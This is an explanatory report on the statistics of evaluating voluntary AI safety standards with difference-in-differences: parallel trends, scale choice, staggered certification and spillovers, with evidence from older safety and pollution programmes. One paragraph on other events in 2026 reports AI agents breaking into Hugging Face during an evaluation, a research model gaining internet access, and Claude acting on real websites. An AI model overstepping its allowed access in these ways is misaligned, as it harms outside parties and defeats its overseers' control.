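Anticipation is easy to confuse with a failure of parallel trends, because adopters' scores rise before the certificate date in both cases. If audit preparation caused the rise, it is part of the standard's effect, and an earlier baseline captures it. If the company was improving anyway, the rise suggests bias, and an earlier baseline gives that bias more time to build up. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the scores alone. A dated board decision to seek certification would help, if the company would release it.

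*From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) treats parallel trends and no anticipation as separate assumptions and derives ranges for the effect on adopters when either or both fail. Such a range suits certification better than a single number, but it can be very wide when both assumptions are relaxed.

Companies can also adopt a standard while making other efforts that nobody records, such as hiring extra testing staff. Marx and colleagues show that parallel trends then requires the average change in what such effort would add without the standard to be the same for adopters and non-adopters. They find this especially unlikely when the effort also makes the treatment work better, as extra testing staff probably would for a company setting up a management system.

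### The choice of scale

Parallel trends can hold on one scale but not on another. In a second invented example, every adopter goes from meeting 80 per cent of the listed practices to 90 per cent, and every comparison company goes from 40 to 60 per cent. Adopters gained 10 percentage points and comparison companies gained 20, so the estimated effect is −10 points and the standard appears to do harm.

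The estimate changes if an evaluator uses log odds. The odds are the share of practices a company meets divided by the share it does not meet. Adopters' odds rise from 80/20 = 4 to 90/10 = 9, and comparison companies' odds rise from 40/60 = 0.67 to 60/40 = 1.5. Both groups' odds are multiplied by 2.25, so the difference-in-differences estimate in log odds is zero. An evaluator could also compare how many of their missing practices each group put in place. Adopters put in place half of the practices they had lacked and comparison companies only a third, which makes the standard look helpful.

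| Scale | Change among adopters | Change among comparison companies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| Log odds | +0.81 | +0.81 | 0 |
| Minus the logarithm of the missing share | +0.69 | +0.41 | +0.29 |

All three scales rank companies in the same order. They differ in how much weight they give to an improvement near the top.

In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020, published in *Econometrica* in 2023), Roth and Sant'Anna show when the choice of scale does not matter. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of scores only if, without the standard, the share of companies scoring below any given threshold would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both groups. This happens essentially only if adoption was as good as random, if each group's distribution of scores would have stayed the same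 over time, or if the companies divide into one part that meets the first condition and another that meets the second. AI developers chose whether to adopt, and their conduct was changing quickly, so an evaluator has to justify a particular scale.

The data can sometimes rule out parallel trends on every scale. Suppose the share of comparison companies scoring below 50 falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and 20 per cent of adopters started below 50. An equal shift of 40 percentage points would leave −20 per cent of adopters below 50, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna ran this kind of check on American states that raised their minimum wages between 2007 and 2015, and found that an equal shift implied a negative share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour. With 2010 as the starting year, they could not reject an equal shift. They warn that failing to reject it does not prove that the choice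 of scale is harmless. With a handful of developers, the check could detect very little.

Measuring change in percentage points is reasonable if every practice is about equally hard to add. If the last few are the hardest, log odds or the share of practices still missing may describe progress better. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, because in the example that choice alone determines whether the standard appears to have helped.

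*Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) proposes depending less on scale by finding a comparison group whose average before adoption equals that of the adopters. If parallel trends holds, the difference between the groups after adoption is then the effect on adopters, and the result also remains valid under some violations of parallel trends. Such a group may not exist. For example, if every non-adopter scores 40 per cent, no weighted average of them can match adopters that average 80 per cent.

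### Tests of earlier trends

Researchers commonly support the parallel trends assumption by checking whether the groups' outcomes moved together before adoption, according to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the recent literature. The check needs at least two observations from before adoption, because one cannot show a trend. For AI developers, the Transparency Index barely meets this requirement and the AI Safety Index does not.

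Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* (2022) examined how well tests for differing trends before adoption work. Roth searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers with event-study plots, of which 12 had usable data and met the other criteria. For each of these, Roth modelled a steady drift between the groups, just large enough for the usual test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, the bias from this drift was larger than the paper's estimated effect. A 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 95 per cent.

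When a study measures one change before adoption and one after, and both are equally noisy, a steady drift distorts them by the same amount. If noise hides the drift half the time before adoption, the drift will also be mistaken for an effect of adoption half the time afterwards, which is ten times the intended 5 per cent error rate.

With only a short record, an evaluator can easily miss that adopters were already improving faster than comparison companies. In the first example, adopters would have gained 6 points on comparison companies without the standard. Suppose they also gained 6 points in the previous period, and that the estimate of this difference has a standard error of 5 points. The estimate must exceed about 9.8 points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true difference is 6 points, that happens only about 22 per cent of the time, so the evaluator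 would usually report no sign of a problem.

Passing the test can even make the estimate worse. If adopters' baseline scores are too low by chance, their earlier rise looks flat and their later rise looks large. Keeping only studies with flat earlier trends favours such errors. In Roth's calculations, the extra bias went in the same direction as the drift in all but two of the 12 papers, and for the average effect it added as much as 48 per cent to the original bias. Longer records help against a steady drift, but they help little if the cause of adoption arose just before the decision.

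Even with perfect measurement, a test of earlier trends can miss a failure of the parallel trends assumption. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) shows that trends can be exactly parallel before adoption even though the assumption fails afterwards. Bonhomme's *Back to Feedback* (2025) shows the same with only three periods. For example, a developer might appoint a new chief executive who both applies for certification and expands safety testing. Scores from earlier years would not reflect either decision. In the job training data, the earlier trends differed by only $198, with a standard error of $280, yet the difference-in-differences estimate was wrong by $1,827.

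A clear divergence in earlier trends is still a useful warning. But according to *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), dropping the adopters whose earlier trends diverge brings back the bias that Roth describes, unless the statistical method accounts for that choice. The paper develops such a method, which estimates the effect only for the adopters that remain. With four known certificates among AI developers, that might be an estimate for one or two companies.

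### Bounds on the bias

Rambachan and Roth, in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), replace the pass-or-fail test of parallel trends with a range of possible effects. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* explains a version in which the researcher assumes that the violation of parallel trends after adoption is at most M̄ times the largest violation between consecutive periods before it. With M̄ = 1, the researcher assumes that, without the standard, the gap between the groups would have changed no faster after adoption than it did at its fastest before.

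We can apply this to the first example by adding an earlier round of scores, also invented. Adopters' scores rose from 44 to 50 before adoption and comparison companies' scores rose from 27 to 30, so the earlier violation of parallel trends is 6 − 3 = 3 points. In the first period after adoption, the effect then lies within 3 × M̄ points of the estimate of 10.

| M̄ | Largest bias | Range for the effect on adopters |
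|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 to 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 to 16 |
| 3.33 | 10 | 0 to 20 |

With M̄ = 1, the range excludes the true effect of 4 points because the later drift of 6 was twice the earlier one. The range first reaches zero at M̄ = 3.33, the breakdown value. An evaluator can report this value and let readers judge whether the drift could have more than tripled. For the years after 2023, even M̄ = 1 needs justification, given the new laws and much stronger models.

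These ranges ignore random error, which the full method includes and which makes them wider. They also widen in later periods, since drift can accumulate. The greatest weakness with AI developers is that the only benchmark is one earlier change. If the groups had happened to move in parallel in that period, the calculated violation would be zero and the range would shrink to exactly 10 for any value of M̄.

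In Kwon and Roth's *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (2024), the researcher states in advance how likely parallel-trends violations of different sizes are, then updates these beliefs using the earlier trends. This can be more informative than relying only on the worst case if the prior beliefs are sound. Data from many earlier periods can help set these beliefs, but for AI developers they would be mostly judgement.

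### What matching can repair

Evaluators can also compare adopters with companies that have similar measured characteristics (covariates), such as size, type of customer, home country or existing certificates. This reduces bias when those characteristics explain why the groups would have changed differently even without the standard. If companies with large corporate customers were more likely to adopt and also faced growing pressure to publish test results, comparing only companies with such customers removes that source of bias.

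Matching also shrinks the initial gap between the groups, which reduces the bias from gaps that fade over time. In the job training study, Ghanem and colleagues adjusted for age, education, marital status and ethnicity. The initial earnings gap fell from $12,119 to $6,113, and the bias fell from $1,827 to $642. They also studied the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Adjusting for local population and economic conditions cut the initial difference in death rates from 53.7 to 3.5 per 100,000 people. Fading differences could then cause hardly any bias, but state governments' choices might still have reflected later changes in mortality that they foresaw. Ghanem and colleagues consider this unlikely if those changes came from hard-to-predict events such as disease outbreaks, but a developer can foresee its own hiring plans far more easily.

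An evaluator can match on earlier scores too, though this replaces parallel trends with a different assumption: among companies with the same earlier score, adoption must be unrelated to what they would have done next. If each extra point before adoption predicts θ extra points afterwards, the estimate in the first example becomes:

(70 − 40) − θ × (50 − 30)

With θ = 1, the estimate is 10, the same as the difference-in-differences estimate. With θ = 0.8, it is 14, which corrects for a lead that would have faded. Both estimates are wrong if adopters were about to improve for reasons not reflected in their scores.

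Matching companies on recorded traits does not remove bias from unrecorded causes of both adoption and improvement, such as a private plan or a new chief executive, except as far as the recorded traits reflect them. It also does not restore a baseline that audit preparation has already changed. Matching on something the standard itself affects, such as the number of risk managers after certification, can remove part of the effect being estimated. Even matching on a fixed trait can leave bias if that trait affects how an unrecorded trait's influence changes over time. For example, careful leadership might matter more each year at companies with large models, so two companies with equally large models could still diverge if one has more careful leaders.

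Each added characteristic also leaves fewer companies to compare. An evaluator may well find no uncertified frontier developer with the same size, customers and earlier score as Anthropic.

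## Which companies can serve as a comparison group

A company makes a poor comparison if the standard has already changed its conduct, however closely it resembles an adopter. Companies usually adopt a standard on different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. An evaluator can therefore choose among companies that adopted earlier, will adopt later or never adopt, but the standard may have affected companies in any of these groups.

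### Companies that adopted earlier

A company that already holds a certificate can look like a usable comparison for a newly certified one, because its own status no longer changes. For years economists made this comparison without intending to, because their usual regression for staggered adoption, known as two-way fixed effects, includes it automatically:

score = company's level + date's level + β × adopted + error

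Here "adopted" is 1 from the adoption date onwards and 0 before it. The company's level captures lasting differences between companies, and the date's level captures changes that affect every company's score. Researchers interpret β as the effect of adoption.

Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that β is a weighted average of all the difference-in-differences estimates that compare two groups over two periods. Estimates get more weight when they involve larger groups or groups that adopt near the middle of the record. With an early adopter, a late adopter and a company that never adopts, there are four such estimates. Three use a comparison company that has not yet adopted. The fourth compares the late adopter with the early adopter after the early adopter has been certified.

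An invented example shows what goes wrong. In it, no score would have changed without the standard, so the figures below are entirely the standard's effects.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Late adopter | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Between periods 2 and 3 the late adopter gains 5 points from adopting, while the early adopter's effect grows from 10 to 20. Comparing the two gives:

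5 − (20 − 10) = −5

The estimate is negative even though the standard helped both companies, because it treats the early adopter's further gain as the change that would have happened without the standard. The comparison between periods 1 and 2 is sound and gives 10. With only these two companies, the regression weights both comparisons equally and gives β = 2.5, which is smaller than any of the three effects in the table and well below their average of 11.7. Adding one company that never adopts raises β to 7.5, which is still too low.

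This error arises only when an effect changes after adoption. The comparison would have given the correct 5 if the early adopter's effect had stayed at 10, and 11 if it had faded from 10 to 4. Both patterns are plausible for ISO/IEC 42001.

Goodman-Bacon found a large error of this kind in a well-known study of American divorce law. The regression implied that letting one spouse end a marriage prevented about 3 suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5.

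### Effects by group and date

The usual remedy is to estimate many small effects from sound comparisons and average them afterwards. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, sort adopters into groups by adoption date. They write ATT(g, t) for the average effect, at date t, on the companies that first adopted at date g. Without adjustment for company characteristics, the estimate is:

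ATT(g, t) = (change among group g from just before g to t) − (change among comparison companies over the same dates)

The comparison companies must not have adopted the standard by date t. In the example, comparing each adopter with a company that never adopts and stays at zero gives the correct estimates, 10 and 20 for the early adopter and 5 for the late one. The researcher then chooses how to average these estimates, for instance by adoption date or by time since adoption.

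A related method, imputation, estimates company and date levels using only observations from before adoption and from companies that never adopt. It then predicts what each adopter would have scored without adopting and subtracts that prediction from the actual score.

These methods don't correct for self-selection. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied theirs to American states that raised their minimum wages between 2001 and 2007. They found no loss of teenage jobs with a two-way regression that allowed for regional differences over time, but found evidence of a loss when they estimated effects separately for each group and date. They also tested for parallel trends and found evidence against them, so they advised readers to interpret the result with care.

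The older regression may also do less damage in practice than the example suggests. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and re-estimated them with newer methods. The sign changed in 14.9 per cent of comparisons with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and in 12.0 per cent of comparisons with imputation. Some of those changes were only noise. Using a model, Hull estimates the chance of a statistically significant regression estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4 per cent in the first comparison and 0.7 per cent in the second. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors on average 40 per cent larger for the first method and 9 per cent larger for imputation.

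AI developers are a less favourable case than Hull's sample, in which an average of 40 per cent of units never adopted the policy. An evaluator of frontier developers may have few such companies or none. Sign changes were more common where more units had adopted the policy before the data began. Under the first method, each additional 10 percentage points of such units was associated with 7.3 points more sign changes. Hull also excluded studies with fewer than about ten independent groups from these comparisons, a rule that would exclude most studies of frontier developers.

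### What the order of certifications allows

Among the largest developers, three certificates have public dates. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025, and Microsoft on 25 March 2025 (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). Without dates for IBM and Salesforce, an evaluator cannot assign them to a group or safely use them as comparison companies.

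Suppose only these three companies were comparable, their scopes were the same, and someone had scored them every month.

| Adopter | Months with a usable comparison | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | November and December 2024 | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| AWS | January and February 2025 | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | January and February 2025 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft | None | None |

The evaluator could estimate six monthly effects, four for AWS and two for Anthropic, but none for Microsoft or for any company after February 2025.

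The same loss occurs whenever every comparable company adopts. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three regions that adopt a policy in periods 2, 3 and 4 respectively. By period 4 there are six group-by-date effects, but researchers can estimate only the three from periods 2 and 3. Another ten periods of data would not let them estimate any more. Imputation does not solve this because, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains, once everyone has adopted, there are no untreated observations from which to estimate the level for that date. Researchers studying a safety standard therefore lose the most useful result, which is whether any improvement lasted.

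No project actually scored these companies monthly. The second and third rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in May 2024 and December 2025, and all three certificates were issued between those dates. The companies therefore appear in the index data to have been certified at the same time, so the group-by-date method reduces to ordinary difference-in-differences, and the comparison group must consist of developers that were still uncertified in December 2025.

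Starting the record later would be worse, because an evaluator who began with the July 2025 round of the AI Safety Index would have no earlier score for Anthropic. *Difference-in-Differences with "Bad Controls"* (2026) drops groups that had already adopted when the record begins, because the parallel trends assumption does not generally identify the effect on them and they cannot serve as a comparison group without further assumptions.

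### Companies that will adopt later

Later adopters can be a useful comparison because they eventually chose the same standard, so they may resemble early adopters in ways that nobody recorded, such as how seriously their managers take audits. Including them also enlarges the comparison group, which may make estimates more precise, according to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021).

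Later adopters may already be preparing for the audit when they serve as the comparison group, perhaps because a rival's certificate led customers to ask for one. Suppose certification raises an early adopter's score by 10 points while preparation raises a later adopter's score by 3. Comparing the two would then give an estimated effect of 7 points instead of 10.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes a version of parallel trends in which the comparison groups must still be untreated at a time δ after the date being studied. An evaluator can require this gap, which should be at least as long as the time companies spend preparing for the treatment.

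Even a short gap removes nearly every comparison in the monthly calendar above. If δ is three months, only Microsoft can serve as a comparison for AWS, and only in November 2024. If δ is four months, no comparison remains. IBM's process took under three months, but a company with weaker routines would probably need longer.

Later adopters would be more useful if developers had sought certification years apart. A company certified in 2028 might serve well as a comparison for one certified in 2024, at least until 2026. But an evaluator working in December 2026 can't distinguish it from companies that will never adopt, and has to treat them all as companies that have not adopted.

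Using companies that never adopt requires a different assumption, that adopters were on the same path as companies that did not want the certificate or did not think they needed it. A developer that still has no certificate after its rivals and customers have embraced the standard may be unusually careless about risk, or it may have internal rules that it considers stricter. Neither kind of developer is clearly comparable to Anthropic or Microsoft.

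### Companies that never adopt

A company without certification can still change its conduct because others were certified. This effect is called a spillover, and it can occur among frontier developers in many ways. In the Frontier Model Forum, for instance, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft can share information about risks with Google, Meta and OpenAI. A risk manager who learned to write impact assessments at a certified developer can take the method to a new employer. A bank that receives a certificate from one supplier may ask the next for equivalent evidence, and that supplier may run the tests without applying for a certificate.

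Developers also copy each other's published safety frameworks, but this is a spillover from certification only if certification prompted the practice they copy. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so a company that imitated that policy was not responding to the certificate. If the company copied a risk procedure that Anthropic had introduced to pass the audit, the copying would be a spillover.

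Choosing comparison companies from another country does little to ensure that the standards haven't affected them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, examines the safety commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. They closely resemble the commitments that 16 companies, of which only Zhipu AI was Chinese, had made at an international summit in Seoul that May. Both sets include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for security, and some of the wording is identical.

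The Seoul commitments centre on danger thresholds and what a company will do if a model reaches them, while the Chinese commitments cover data security and open-source models more fully. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones, but a research institute under China's industry ministry announced the Chinese commitments, so government pressure may explain some of the signatures. The article also compares only the companies' promises, not their conduct.

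Even so, the finding limits DeepSeek's usefulness as a comparison company for evaluating the Seoul commitments. From December 2024, an evaluator would be comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with one that had made similar promises in China. At best, the comparison would show the effect of what the Seoul text added to the Chinese one, such as the thresholds. It could find no difference even if making such promises had improved conduct in both countries.

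Spillovers can be large enough to hide a programme's whole effect. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's main trade association responded with a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership from 1990. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000. They measured how other firms' share prices moved in the five days after each of 92 other accidents that injured or killed someone.

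Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. The loss was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and negligible afterwards. It shrank mainly for accidents at member firms, but members' own shares were no better protected than non-members' shares. A comparison of members with non-members would therefore have found no benefit, although both groups were better off than before.

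Barnett and King measured investors' reactions, not safety. Investors may have responded to better public relations, or something else could have changed around 1990, although Barnett and King found no sign that fading memories of Bhopal explained the result. For an evaluator of AI standards, the study is mainly a warning about the comparison group, because finding no difference between adopters and non-adopters does not establish that a standard did nothing.

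### How spillovers change the estimate

If parallel trends would have held without the standard, difference-in-differences gives:

estimate = effect on adopters − spillover to comparison companies

In the following invented cases, the standard raises adopters' scores by 10 points, and every company would have gained 6 points anyway.

| | Change among adopters | Change among comparison companies | Estimate |
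|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Comparison companies copy adopters and gain 4 points | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Risky work moves to comparison companies, which lose 4 points | 16 | 2 | 14 |

When non-adopters copy good practice, the standard looks less effective than it is, even though it has helped more companies. Displacement makes the standard look more effective than it is. A certified developer might refuse a customer who wants a model without the usual safeguards, and the customer might then go to an uncertified developer that agrees. In the extreme case, adopters gain 10 points and an equal number of comparison companies lose 10, so the estimate is 20 although average conduct across the industry has not changed.

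Displacement can happen inside a company too. If a certificate covers only the product division, managers could move a risky project to a research division outside its scope. Comparing certified and uncertified units would then make the certificate appear to have caused an improvement, even though the project had only moved.

An evaluator could look for spillovers by ranking the uncertified companies by their exposure to adopters, such as how many customers or former employees they share. If the most exposed companies improved faster, that would suggest they were copying adopters. This would be weak evidence with only four or five uncertified companies. The companies least exposed to spillovers would make the best comparison group in that respect, but they are also likely to differ most from the adopters in size, customers and national law.

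### Other events in the same years

Apart from any spillovers, other commitments, laws and incidents changed developers' conduct while the first certificates were coming into use. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such an event only if the event changed the average conduct of both groups by the same amount.

The table applies this test to three certified companies (Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft) and three that it treats as uncertified for illustration (Google, Meta and OpenAI).

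| Date | Event | Which of the six it reached | Does it cancel out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | All six | Partly: all signed, but some had more left to do |
| February 2025 | Frameworks published around the Paris AI summit | First frameworks from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft; the others already had one | No |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | All except Meta signed | No |
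| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Large frontier developers, certified or not | Partly: same duties, unequal changes |
| July to October 2026 | Incidents involving AI agents | OpenAI and Anthropic directly, the rest through public pressure | Only the shared pressure |
| September 2026 | White House accord, with outside audits to follow | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No |

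The effects of the Seoul commitments nearly cancel out in the comparison because all six companies signed at the same time. They don't cancel out fully because signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had one. Suppose publishing a first framework adds 3 points to a practice score (an invented figure). Two of the three certified companies gain 3 points, an average of 2 across the group, while only Meta gains among the other three, an average of 1. The estimated effect of certification is then 1 point too high. If Anthropic is the only adopter and is compared with the same three companies, the estimate is 1 point too low, because Anthropic gains nothing.

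The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, so comparing certified companies with Meta mixes the effect of the certificate with that of the code. An evaluator could leave Meta out and keep Google and OpenAI, which did sign. But the code appeared after all three certificates, and certification may have made signing easier. If it did, improvements due to the code are partly an effect of certification, and choosing comparison companies that also signed would remove those improvements from the estimate.

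SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law applies whether or not a company is certified, but it may affect the two groups differently, because a company that already met the requirements had little to change. If certified companies were already closer to meeting them, the law would raise uncertified companies' scores more and make certification look less effective from 2026 onwards.

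The agent incidents affected companies individually as well as together. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Public alarm may have pushed every developer towards tighter controls. Comparing companies cancels out that shared effect, but not each company's response to its own incidents. Researchers also should not simply adjust for incidents, because a safety standard might help prevent them.

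The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, changes the comparison group. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. If the companies meet the deadline, Google, Meta and OpenAI will enter 2027 with outside auditors, and comparing them with Anthropic will show at most what an ISO certificate adds to another kind of audit. To estimate the effect of certification on companies that would otherwise have had no outside audit, researchers need evidence of the companies' conduct from before the accord.

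## What studies of older voluntary standards found

Researchers who studied older standards had far more organisations to compare than those studying AI developers have. Thousands of factories never adopted the standard, and government agencies had recorded injuries, accidents and emissions for years. Conditions for difference-in-differences are rarely better, yet the estimates range from a 20 per cent fall in injuries to a rise in pollution.

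### OHSAS 18001 and injuries at work

International certification bodies published OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for health and safety at work, in 1999. A company had to identify hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how well they worked, and an independent auditor then checked the system.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined private records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data on individual workplaces from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The records run from 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones before they were certified, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the standard's effect.

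To deal with this self-selection, they used propensity score matching, which estimates each workplace's probability of adopting from its recorded traits and pairs adopters with non-adopters that had a similar probability. Toffel describes the procedure in *Prioritizing people*, a report from BSI, which sells certification. The team compared each certified workplace with its match over several years before and after the certification date. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

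The matching used only recorded traits, so an unrecorded cause, such as a new plant manager, could still account for part of the fall. Employers also keep the injury records themselves, so the counts may be wrong. A new safety system may lead staff to report more minor injuries, which would hide part of the benefit, and a manager who wants to keep the certificate has a reason to leave cases out.

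Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, used violations of safety rules in a US Department of Labor database instead of employers' own injury counts. No public list of certified companies existed, so they searched the websites, annual reports and press coverage of 8,477 listed American manufacturers. They found 374 with at least one certificate and had enough information to study 211. They compared each adopter with an average of about 28 companies in the same industry that had similar profitability and between half and twice its assets.

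They then subtracted the median change in the comparison group from the adopter's own change, which is difference-in-differences, though they used another name for it. Preparing for certification usually takes six to 18 months, so they measured changes from two years before the certificate. By the certificate year, adopters' violations per 10,000 employees had fallen significantly relative to those of the comparison companies.

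The number of recorded violations depends on how often inspectors visit and how strict they are, as well as on how safe a factory is. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. If inspectors treated factories with OHSAS 18001 certificates the same way, recorded violations could fall at those factories even if they were no safer.

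Lo and colleagues matched companies on profitability because they lacked the resources to collect safety records for every listed company. They also counted a company as an adopter from its first certificate, which might cover only one of its factories. They describe their sample as "free from endogeneity issues", partly because adopters and comparison companies had not diverged in the year before preparation began. That claim is too confident, because Roth found that such tests often miss differences in trends that would bias the estimate.

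Effects are harder to establish with only a few companies. In a much smaller study, *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, Ghahramani and Summala (2015) followed three certified and three uncertified companies in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009, using the companies' own injury records. They found no significant effect across the six companies. Injuries fell clearly at only one certified company, from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees a year to 4.9. Its rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, the year before it obtained the certificate, so the fall may have had another cause.

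The result for the second certified company depends on whether 2007, the year it was certified, counts as before or after adoption. Ghahramani and Summala count it as after, and the average rate falls from 4.1 to 3.8. If it counts as before, the average rises from 3.9 to 4.8.

The third company's rate barely changed, from 3.1 to 3.2 injuries per 100 employees. A 20 per cent fall would have been about 0.6, but the spread of the company's yearly rates implies a standard error of about 1.3 for the change. The Iranian result is therefore compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the American one.

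### Responsible Care before outside audits

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The trade association could revoke a company's membership for persistent failure but never did. In these respects the early programme was closer to the White House commitments on AI than to a certified standard.

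In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Their data covered 1987 to 1996 and came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the emissions expected for its size and industry.

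Companies that polluted more than their industry's norm were more likely to be members, the opposite of the self-selection into OHSAS 18001. In a regression that compared members with non-members that had similar recorded traits, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly. A second regression controlled for every lasting difference between companies and showed no significant effect. This approach is less open to bias from fixed traits, but its estimate of the programme's effect comes only from companies that joined or left after 1990. Membership grew only from 130 companies to 160 by 1996, so few companies did either.

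Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and researchers without a comparison group might have attributed that fall to Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. They suggest the programme may have helped non-members more by drawing public attention to them, a spillover like the one in Barnett and King's study of share prices. But non-members may have improved for unrelated reasons.

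In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed self-selection with instruments, which are factors that make a company more or less likely to adopt a standard but have no other influence on the outcome. They used the fact that a company joins Responsible Care as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately.

Their example is Dow Chemical. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the required work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Researchers can therefore compare plants whose sister plants are under this kind of pressure with plants whose sister plants aren't.

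For each plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger averaged several characteristics over the company's other plants, leaving out the plant itself. These included the share of pollution subject to strict federal technology rules, how dirty the plants' lines of business were, and the education and income of people living nearby. In its simplest form, with one instrument that divides plants into two groups, the calculation is:

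effect of membership = difference in pollution between the groups / difference in membership between the groups

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of plants with regulated sister plants are in the programme, against 50 per cent of other plants, and that pollution is 1 per cent higher in the first group. The instrument changed membership for only 20 plants in every 100, so the estimated effect of membership is 1 / 0.20, or a 5 per cent increase in pollution.

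The method fails if a company uses what it learned in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana, because the instrument then affects the outcome directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked whether their instruments gave conflicting estimates and found no sign that they did, but instruments that were all biased in the same way could also pass this check. Single-plant companies, about a quarter of the sample, have no sister plants, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used membership in the previous year, membership of the trade association before the programme began, and the share of similar plants taking part. Membership in the previous year is a doubtful instrument because a company's unrecorded reasons for joining probably last longer than a year.

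The sample contained 1,523 companies and 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Without instrumental variables, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee appeared to be about 20 per cent higher. With them, the estimate dropped to between 3 and 5 per cent and was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Unlike the Iranian result, this nearly rules out a useful benefit, if the instruments are valid. In some models where the effect could vary over time, members' pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-members, more than the typical plant's yearly improvement of 6 per cent.

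The number of employees is only a rough measure of output. A plant that automated its production would appear to pollute more per employee even if its emissions stayed the same. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore also tested total pollution and again found no reduction.

### The same programme and industrial accidents

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result when they measured accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Their instrument was pollution regulation, which made joining cheaper but, they argue, had little to do with accidents (a chimney filter, for example, does not prevent falls).

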